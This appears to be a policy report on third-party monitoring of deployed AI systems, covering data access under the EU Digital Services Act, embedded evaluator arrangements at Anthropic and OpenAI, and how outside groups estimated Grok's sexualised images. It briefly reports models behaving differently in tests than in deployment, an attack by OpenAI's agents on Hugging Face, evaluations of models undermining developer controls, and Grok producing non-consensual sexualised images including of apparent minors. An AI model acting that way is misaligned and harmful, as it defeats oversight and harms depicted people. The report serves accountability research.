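# Third-party monitoring of deployed AI systems and standardised transparency reporting

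## What it means to monitor an AI system in use, and who does it

Post-deployment monitoring is the repeated collection of information on how an AI system in real use behaves, how people use it and how it affects them. Similarly, drug regulators have long watched for side effects after a medicine goes on sale, and accident boards have long investigated crashes. The companies that make and run AI systems hold most of the useful records. In third-party monitoring, people who neither make nor run a system, and who do not answer to those who do, try to find out what it does. They include academic researchers, journalists, civil society groups, auditors and public bodies.

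These outsiders rely heavily on what companies disclose. A transparency report is a document or data record in which an organisation discloses facts about its AI system or its practices. A reporting standard is a set of shared rules on what such a report contains, how to measure each item and when to update it. Without shared rules, two companies can use the same name for figures that measure different things.

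### From the model developer to the patient

An AI product usually passes through several organisations before it reaches anyone. A model developer trains the model. A host, often a cloud company, runs the model on its servers and sells access. An application maker builds a product on top, and a deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses that product in its own work. The last group is the affected people, some of whom never use the system, such as a job applicant whose CV it sorted. These terms are close to those in *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Laws often use "provider" for whoever develops a system or puts it on the market, so the term can cover both the model developer and the application maker.

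The word "chain" is a simplification, since one company can hold several positions. OpenAI, for example, develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and makes the application. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to trace business relationships, starting from 36 large model providers, and finds a network of about 9,700 organisations that contains loops. Its coverage is densest around the large providers and leaves out private deals, so it is probably least complete for the hospitals and employers at the far end of the chain.

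*Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) describes the medical use of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. A company called Nabla had adapted Whisper to medical language and built a tool that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it. Whisper sometimes produces sentences that nobody spoke, which raises the question of who had the information to work out how often that happened to patients.

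OpenAI knew how it had trained Whisper and had warned against using the model in "high-risk domains". But anyone can download Whisper (one version had over 4.2 million downloads in a month from a single platform), and developers do not see how people use downloaded copies. Nabla knew the scale of use, an estimated 7 million visits, but it erased the original audio for what it called data safety reasons, so nobody could later compare a transcript with the conversation. The patient knew what they had said, and the clinician could correct a note from memory, one visit at a time. The hospital had the medical record, which would contain any sign that a wrong note had led to wrong treatment.

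Outside researchers had none of this, so they tested Whisper on other recordings. One group found 187 invented passages in more than 13,000 clear audio snippets, or about 1.4 per cent. Allison Koenecke and Mona Sloane judged nearly 40 per cent of the invented passages they found in snippets from a research archive to be harmful or concerning. These results are useful for assessing Whisper, but they do not establish the error rate of Nabla's adapted version in a clinic.

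*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) argues that secrecy is only part of the problem, at least in hiring. A CV parser may show no bias by itself and still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off score. The vendor has little view of how employers use its tool, the employer cannot inspect the vendor's algorithm, and an auditor gets limited access to both. The paper claims that even with full cooperation, no single actor could see enough to audit the whole system. That seems too strong, because if full cooperation includes pooling the components for a joint test, somebody could run one. The paper's evidence is a literature review and a reading of three laws, with no attempted audit. Still, the claim is convincing as a description of ordinary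 practice, and the same problem occurs on a smaller scale with system prompts, the standing instructions that organisations put in front of a user's question. Several organisations along the chain may each add some, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each can see only its own. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that some risks come from the way the parts interact and appear only when the deployer puts the assembled system to work.

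### Three kinds of information, and the case for joining them

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts information about AI systems in use into the three kinds shown in the table. The last column shows how much of each kind is made public, based on the review in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

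| Kind of information | Examples | Who usually has it | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage | Volume of use by sector or region; minutes of downtime | Hosts | Surveys, voluntary self-reports, public registries, summary statistics from a few developers |
| Application usage | What people ask for (CV screening, therapy); whether the application can browse the web; chat logs that users agree to share | Application makers | Some user feedback and flaw reports, in no common format |
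| Impacts and incidents | Harms and near misses; refused requests and closed accounts; effects on jobs | Scattered; often best seen by observers | Voluntary incident databases that do not fit together |

Their main claim is that each kind of data is much more useful when combined with the other two. Suppose two therapy chatbots each attract 40 reports of dangerous advice in a month. On incident data alone, they look equally bad. But usage data shows that the first handled 4 million conversations and the second 400,000, so the rates are 1 report per 100,000 conversations and 1 per 10,000. Integration data shows that both run on the same model, so the model alone cannot explain the gap. The cause might be something the second chatbot's maker added, who its users are, or how readily they complain. If the two ran on different models, the second chatbot's model might also be the cause, and every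 other product built on it might have the same problem.

Stein and colleagues also want the information to lead to action. They point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which combines population-wide data on a drug with individual doctors' observations and can then change the drug's warning label or take it off the market. They note that incident reporting in hospitals works best when standard corrective actions follow. Transport accident investigation has cut deaths sharply, though only in high-income countries.

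All of that evidence comes from outside AI, and Stein and colleagues' paper is a position paper. In April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still listed collecting and linking the three kinds as an open problem, so the idea is plausible but mostly untried in AI. It also has drawbacks, which Stein and colleagues mostly concede. Chat logs contain private matters. Usage by sector can reveal gaps in the market to competitors. A company that must publish its misuse figures has a reason to detect less misuse. If people run openly released models on their own hardware, there may be no host to ask for data. Stein and Dunlop also worry that a government's ability to scan citizens' conversations with AI limits their freedom. Stein and colleagues nonetheless want governments to lead, because companies have little incentive to share data and outsiders lack access.

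### What practitioners say is missing

Another way to divide the field is by what the monitor wants to find out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this in its report NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which proposes six categories. The right-hand column gives examples for a medical scribe.

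| Category | NIST's question | For a medical scribe, for instance |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do notes still match the conversation after an update? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | How often does it fail in clinic hours? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Do doctors read the note before approving it? |
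| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can an intruder get at the recordings? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does the storage of audio follow health privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do some groups of patients get worse care? |

Rao and colleagues started from 23 papers and a draft set of categories, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with federal staff, companies, academics and civil society. They report over 250 participants, though their attendance figures for the three sessions add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The result is a good catalogue of what practitioners find difficult, but it cannot show how common or harmful each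 difficulty is.

Three gaps affect all six categories. Practitioners have no trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools; one participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." They have little direct access to the internals of the models they use, including the training data. They also have no settled way to pass information up and down the supply chain or to share incidents, partly because each incident database applies its own criteria. Cost, staff shortages, rapid releases and competitive pressure make all of this harder.

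Other complaints are that monitors often lack "ground truth", meaning verified correct answers to check outputs against, and that they know little about who uses a system, even though the risks differ if the users are children. In Nabla's case, the ground truth was lost along with the audio. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject.

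### Monitoring, evaluation and audit

Rao and colleagues count any type of measurement after deployment as monitoring. This does not explain how monitoring differs from an audit, which a workshop participant asked and they list as an open question. It is more practical to define monitoring narrowly, as repeated measurement with no set end while the system stays in use. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a system under controlled conditions before people rely on it, and an audit checks a system, an organisation or a report against stated criteria and ends in a conclusion.

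The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) shows all three. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, evaluated AI scribes by sending every vendor the same two simulated consultations and having medical professionals judge the notes. Of the 20 products it approved, 9 invented content, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed key mental health details in at least one test. Vendors produced the notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. Accuracy counted for 20 of 530 points, with no minimum score.

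The Auditor General's own staff examined the period from January to November 2025 against set criteria and concluded that the responsible ministry did not have consistently effective processes for adopting AI. The report mainly describes a lack of monitoring, and an audit cannot supply the data that monitoring would have collected. For a face-matching service that will let residents register for government services online, the vendor had run one test on 214 people, a group it described as "too small" in its own test report. At the time of the audit, the ministry had no plan to test a more representative group or to monitor bias after launch. It has since reported more diverse user testing, which the auditors have not verified.

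### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

A better evaluation could have done part of the job, because bigger tests are more likely to catch rare errors. If a scribe makes a dangerous error in one visit out of 1,000, two test recordings have about a 0.2 per cent chance of catching it. A tester would need roughly 3,000 recordings to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once. Over 7 million visits, the same error would occur about 7,000 times.

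Tests help less when the conditions of use differ from the test conditions. The same input can produce different outputs, and real users enter inputs that no tester thought of. Stein and Dunlop note that performance may change when someone connects a system to another tool, such as a web browser, and that nobody can anticipate every use or what happens when two AI systems interact. Vendors also update their products, so last year's result may not apply to the current version. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than a hundred experts, found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance.

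Ziosi and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that capability tests measure what a model can do, while risk depends on how likely and how severe harm is. Testers may also give a model less computing power or weaker tools than later users will. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models now behave differently in tests than in deployment. For those models, more testing of the same kind could make testers more confident without improving their knowledge of how the models behave in use.

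### Who does the monitoring

Companies monitor their own systems, and they have the best data for it. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work between developers and the organisations that adopt their products. Under this division, developers track stability and drift (gradual change in how the system performs), and adopters check that the product is safe in clinical work. Separate data stores can keep either side from seeing the other's data, and neither has much reason to publish bad results.

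A company may also hire an assessor, who can get access that the public cannot. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. An assessor working on those terms may be called "external" but is not strictly a third party, however competent the work.

Independent outsiders choose their own questions and publish what they find, but they usually have less access to the system. Many can do only black-box testing, which means sending inputs and reading outputs without seeing code, weights or logs. Studies that Ziosi and colleagues cite suggest that such testing misses risks. Public auditors sometimes have both independence and access. Ontario's auditor, for example, read the bid scores and the vendors' test reports and published unfavourable details from them. But audits are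 occasional, and workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that third-party evaluations are also often one-off events, so lasting outside monitoring is scarce.

### The order of the work

Outside monitoring follows roughly the same order in every sector. Monitors first get access to the system or to data about its use. They then measure its outputs as rates that someone else could reproduce. At the same time, they collect reports of incidents and near misses, which some laws now require companies to file. The monitors or the companies then write up the results in a form that allows comparison between systems, and update the record as the systems change. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to do something like this for their content moderation decisions. Someone then has to check that the reports are true. After that, the findings go to a regulator, a court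 or a public buyer with the power to order a repair, restrict a use or take the system out of service.

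## Getting access to a deployed system and its data

Outsiders can study a deployed system in several ways, from reading what it posts in public to working inside the company. Methods that involve more access reveal more, but most of them depend on the company's consent, which gives the company a say in what outsiders examine and publish. The main exception is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest online platforms.

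### Studying a system without the company's help

Studying public outputs takes little beyond staff time. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, posts images where anyone can see them, so outsiders could count them without asking permission. Private chatbot conversations and a hospital's AI scribe produce no public outputs to collect. Even on a public platform, researchers cannot see what the company removed before they looked, or why the platform showed a post to one person and not another. The company can also restrict access by putting pages behind a login or by blocking scraping (automated copying of pages).

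A researcher can also open test accounts and record what the system shows them. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe doing this during the 2024 US presidential and 2025 German federal elections in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. Their accounts captured every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed delivered, and its attached data. This produces a record of the system's output that the company has not filtered, but it doesn't show what real voters saw, because a test account has only the habits its owner gives it. Running many accounts is laborious, and fake accounts often break a platform's rules. A company that spots them can close them or treat them differently, which is worse for the research because nobody may notice.

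Large-scale testing usually requires an application programming interface (API), through which a researcher's own software sends requests and receives answers. With a language model, a tester can send the same 10,000 questions every month and compare the replies. But the consumer product may add a system prompt, filters and memory of earlier chats, so a result from the API may not hold for the app. The company sets the price and the quota, and it can cancel the account. Once it retires a version of the model, nobody can repeat the old test on it. The price alone can keep researchers out. X, for example, charged $5,000 a month for one tier of its API.

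Users can also donate their own records to researchers. EU data protection law lets people request a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, and a browser extension can record what a volunteer sees. For chatbots, these donations are the main way outsiders can read real conversations. Volunteers are rarely typical users, and people who had a humiliating or harmful conversation may be the least willing to share it. The logs can also contain private information about other people, so researchers need secure storage and an ethics review. A company can strip fields from the export or block the extension. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected the political adverts that volunteers saw, saying that the tool broke its rules on scraping.

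### Terms that forbid testing, and the case for a safe harbour

Terms of service are contracts, and those for AI products commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, extract outputs automatically or reverse-engineer the model. These clauses legitimately protect companies against fraud and copying. But testing whether a chatbot can be persuaded to give dangerous advice requires trying to persuade it, and a careful test may look just like an attack in the company's logs. The company can close the tester's account. It may also be able to sue, which is a serious threat to a doctoral student or a small charity even if the company would probably lose.

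A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from such consequences if they meet set conditions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, supports safe harbours for third-party evaluators as a way to learn more than developers disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for "targeted" safe harbours, which would protect good-faith research and auditing only if the auditor follows established best practice. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from the protection.

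For protection to be useful, a company would have to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts. Existing protection is narrower. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not bind companies, and it is little help to someone testing for racial bias or bad medical advice, since neither is a security flaw.

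Attackers might pose as researchers, but conditions on testers can deal with much of this problem. The conditions could require testers to register in advance, stay away from other users' data and report dangerous flaws privately before publishing. However, a company that knows which accounts belong to testers could give those accounts a better-behaved system. To prevent this, an independent body could hold the list and open it only if a dispute arises.

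Brundage and colleagues say that a safe harbour must avoid a "liability gap", such as a patient having nobody to sue after a tester leaks their chats. The simplest solution is to block the company's claims against the researcher but not the patient's. Somebody must also decide which researchers are acting in good faith. If the company decides, it can exclude its critics, so a regulator or university body looks preferable, even if it is slower. Such a safe harbour would not require the company to share its logs.

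### The right to data under Article 40 of the DSA

Article 40 does create such an obligation, but only for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In July 2025 these included Amazon, TikTok, X and Wikipedia, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. Researchers can use Article 40 to study the AI that recommends posts, targets adverts or moderates content on those services. It does not cover a hospital's AI scribe or an employer's CV-sorting tool.

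Article 40 gives researchers two separate rights. One, in Article 40(12), covers data that is publicly accessible on the platform, and researchers apply to the platform itself. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure and need it for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections. They do not need a university post, so staff of non-profit groups can qualify.

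Article 40(4) covers internal data, and its conditions are stricter. The applicant must belong to a research organisation and promise to publish the results free of charge. The procedure is as follows:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, describing the project, the data it needs and how the team will protect them.
2. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base (often Ireland) decides whether to approve the researcher. If it does, it sends the platform a formal request.
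3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it lacks the data, or if handing them over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative.
4. The coordinator rules on the objection within another 15 days.

The European Commission published the detailed rules for this procedure on 2 July 2025. More than ten months later, it was still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Experience with Article 40 therefore comes almost entirely from access to public data, a right that has applied since 2023.

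That experience is mixed even at platforms with a working system. Bekavac and Palmieri took the posts that their test accounts had received and looked for them in the Meta Content Library and the TikTok Research API, which the companies offer to approved researchers. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35 per cent of the posts. Between 17.7 and 23.3 per cent of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was roughly double for political content. The tools also left out much of the information attached to each post. TikTok sends 186 data fields to a web browser but gives researchers only 32. The missing fields include moderation labels and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week, and retrieving the comments on a handful of viral posts could use up that allowance.

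The percentages would differ for other accounts and other months. The finding about missing fields applies more generally, because no approved researcher gets those fields from these tools, whatever the topic. Posts that a platform removed or demoted are also the hardest to obtain, though they are among the most useful for studying harm.

Platforms defend narrow access partly on privacy grounds. Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X cannot call data too sensitive for approved researchers while selling equivalent access to anyone who pays. This is a good answer to X, but it is less convincing for small Instagram accounts, whose owners may not expect to end up in a research archive. Secure storage and limits on publication would address most of that concern.

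### The fine on X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. Only €40 million of the fine concerned researchers' access to data. The rest was for the blue checkmarks on accounts, which the Commission considered deceptive, and for defects in X's public archive of adverts.

On data access, the Commission faulted X for reading the eligibility rules too narrowly, handling applications badly, setting tight limits on the amount and duration of access, and prohibiting researchers by contract from collecting data themselves. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains that, under the Commission's reading, no platform may use price to restrict research, turn people away because of their affiliation or location, or ban scraping in its terms. The Commission also rejected X's narrow definition of systemic risk,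 which X could have used to refuse many projects.

X then had to propose remedies, and the Commission accepted its plan in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will screen applications faster, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them by contract to scrape it. X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes and must then submit an external audit. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit arrangements. The Commission clarified several points in response and accepted the plan.

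The plan leaves X considerable discretion. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without saying how much is appropriate. X also dropped its contractual ban on scraping but made no promise to let scrapers' software through. Much will depend on what the audit checks. If the auditor only confirms that an application form and a fee waiver exist, the audit will reveal very little. Comparing X's data with what test accounts receive would be a much better check, and the work on Instagram and TikTok suggests that it is feasible.

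X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, for the Associated Press, that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X. The department argues that the Commission is trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission says it has a solid case. If X wins, other platforms will have less reason to follow the Commission's reading of Article 40(12). Even if X loses, a researcher it wrongly refused data access in 2023 will have waited about three years for a remedy.

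### Working inside the company

No law comparable to Article 40 gives researchers access to AI developers' internal systems, so the deepest access depends on contracts. Brundage and colleagues point out that without such access, outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. Evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

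Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their models. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses free computing credits from them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement, describes the terms. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a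 redaction was justified.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help rival developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories in the October announcement. METR could at least list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

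OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced more limited arrangements under separate agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of models). Apollo Research and Transluce set out their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further details of all four agreements.

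| Assessor and company | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with laptops, offices and internal tools | No veto; redactions in set categories, on which METR may comment |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
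| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems during training, through analysis of model internals | Researchers working with OpenAI's teams | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably also a test of its monitoring | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent publication, subject to OpenAI's general rules on redaction and delay |
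| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including their raw reasoning | Editorial control, but OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information and to delay publication. In Transluce's case, the material it can ask to have removed includes any "non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an assessor learns inside the company. Transluce is allowed to say if the restrictions seriously affected its conclusions, and an OpenAI oversight committee will receive the full report. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to work around, because those models may be more capable than any the public can test.

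Conversations with staff are also restricted. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee whom the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce says that its access is not comparable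 to an employee's, and it plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for judging such arrangements, which rise as auditors depend less on what the company tells them. At the top level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the upper two levels not yet feasible. An assessor who receives selected records still has to trust the selection. Transluce will at least publish what further access it requested and what OpenAI declined.

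The larger limitation for monitoring AI in use is what the assessments cover. OpenAI says the first ones concentrate on training and internal use, and none of the four covers how the public uses ChatGPT or what happens to users afterwards. Anthropic's arrangement with METR includes incidents, so it may come closer to this. For now, anyone studying how a chatbot treats its users depends largely on test accounts, APIs and donated conversations.

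## Measuring a deployed system from outside

Outsiders can collect posts, replies or chat logs through test accounts, APIs and donated conversations. To produce a figure that would stand up to hostile scrutiny, they have to define the harm, decide which outputs the figure describes, draw a sample, classify it and state how far off the result could be. Grok illustrates how much each of these decisions matters, because five parties measured it within a few weeks and published very different numbers.

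In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results. Several governments opened investigations.

### From 20,000 images to 3 million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online hate and disinformation, estimated how many sexualised images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It drew a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The CCDH classed 12,995 of these as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children, and scaled the counts up to all of the about 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results.

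Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X (4.62 million divided by 20,000). The 12,995 sexualised images in the sample therefore correspond to about 3.0 million on X, and the 101 of children correspond to about 23,000.

A different random sample would have given slightly different counts. The usual way to express this is a 95 per cent interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value for about 95 samples out of 100. For a share p in a sample of n images, the margin on either side is approximately:

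1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p at 0.65 and n at 20,000, the margin of error is 0.66 percentage points, so the interval is 64.3 to 65.6 per cent, or 2.97 to 3.03 million images. For the images of children, the same method gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The margin is about 1 per cent of the first estimate but about 20 per cent of the second, because the second depends on just 101 images.

Breaking a small group down further makes the estimate even less precise. Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, reported that 29 of the 101 images were still publicly accessible in posts on 15 January, which is 29 per cent, with an interval from about 21 to 38 per cent. The figure also depends on what "accessible" means, since Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that images stayed available at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone.

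The size of the total hardly affects the margin on the percentage, but the estimated count is proportional to it. If the figure of 4.6 million images were 5 per cent too high, the estimate of 3 million would be too high by 150,000, about five times the sampling margin. The Times had a separate total of more than 4.4 million images over nine days, from an analytics company that collects posts on X. Since the CCDH counted two more days, the two totals are close enough to make a large error of this kind unlikely.

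These intervals assume a random draw, in which every image has the same chance of selection. Outsiders often cannot make one, because a platform's search tool may favour recent or popular posts and leaves out whatever the company has already deleted. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, also collected 20,000 Grok images, which came from the requests of about 8,500 users (Bouchaud, 2026, *Grok Unleashed*). It did not filter them by content, but it described the collection as "not exhaustive" and did not call it random. If the collection method picked up one user's images in bunches, they would contain less information than 20,000 separate draws, and the true margin would be wider than the formula suggests.

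### What each study counted

The CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The total would therefore include an image made by a woman who asked Grok to edit her own photo to show her in a swimsuit on a beach. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* reports the CCDH's caution that it had not looked at the original photos or the prompts, or determined whether anyone had consented.

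That caution is missing from an AI-written summary in the AI incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. Many of them surely were, but the sample has no data on consent.

Measuring consent requires other data, such as the original post and the request. Bouchaud found that 97.5 per cent of the replies that mentioned Grok came from someone other than the original poster. This is a useful clue, but the figure covers all kinds of requests, and the original poster is not always the person in the picture. According to The Guardian, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin read about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors. It would be wrong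 to multiply 3 million by three-quarters, because the 500 posts were requests, and some requests produce no image while others produce several.

Copyleaks, an AI detection company, gave a much lower estimate than the CCDH. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, quotes its "conservative" figure of roughly one non-consensual sexualised image per minute on 31 December, while the CCDH's total works out at 190 per minute. Both figures can be right, because Copyleaks counted only images it judged non-consensual, and only in the stream of images it was watching.

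| Study | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images, 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, scaled up to 4.4 million | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
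| Trinity College researcher | About 500 posts | Requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors | Nearly 75% |
| Copyleaks | A stream of images on 31 December | Non-consensual sexualised images | About 1 per minute |

The Times's sample was 26 times as large as the CCDH's and, if random, would have had a sampling margin of just over a tenth of a percentage point. Yet the two headline figures, 41 per cent and 65 per cent, are 24 points apart. Much of that gap arises because the lower figure leaves out men and children. Conger and colleagues report that the CCDH's data also show 1.8 million or more sexualised images of women. The two studies therefore largely agree, although someone who saw only the headline figures might conclude that one was badly wrong.

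### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Nobody can look at half a million images by hand in a week, so all three of the larger studies used AI to classify them. An AI classifier makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of truly sexualised images that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless images that it leaves alone. The share it flags is therefore a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

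flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the classifier behind the CCDH's figure had a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, the 65 per cent it flagged would correspond to a true share of 70.6 per cent, or 3.26 million images. With 95 per cent sensitivity and 85 per cent specificity, the true share would be 62.5 per cent, or 2.89 million. Either would be a respectable classifier for a judgement as fuzzy as "sexualised", but the two estimates differ by about 370,000 images, while the sampling interval is only about 60,000 wide.

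The problem is much worse for rare harms. Suppose a classifier for sexualised images of children had a specificity of 99.5 per cent. In a sample of 20,000 images that contained none, it would still flag about 100, and the CCDH reported 101. If the specificity were 99.9 per cent and the sensitivity 90 per cent, those 101 flags would imply about 21,000 such images across X. A difference of less than half a percentage point in specificity can therefore change the estimate from almost none to about 21,000, and no realistic increase in sample size would help.

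Having people check the flagged images removes most false alarms, but it then matters which images they checked. The table that The Decoder reproduces is labelled "AI-assisted analysis", while a CCDH spokesperson described a "manually reviewed, representative sample" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Both descriptions could be true, and they leave open whether people looked at all 20,000 images or only at those an AI tool had flagged. If people checked only the flagged images, the 101 images of children are probably real cases (as far as anyone can judge age from a picture), but the tool may have missed others. At a sensitivity of 80 per cent, for instance, 101 confirmed cases would imply about 126 in the sample and 29,000 on X.

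AI Forensics used Gemini, Google's AI model, to label whether each image showed a person, how old they looked and whether they wore minimal attire. People then checked 100 images and, Bouchaud writes, confirmed the proportions. This is a weak check, because a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and proportions can match by luck if false alarms and misses cancel out. Gemini classified 2 per cent of all the images (about 400) as showing someone aged 18 or younger. People examined these and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. They did not search the other 19,600 images for children whom Gemini had classified as adults, so 30 is better read as a minimum for the sample.

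The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to decide whether they were sexual, then checked "a selection" by hand. The article doesn't give the size of the selection or the error rates. The Times calls the 41 per cent figure conservative, which suggests the reporters preferred to undercount.

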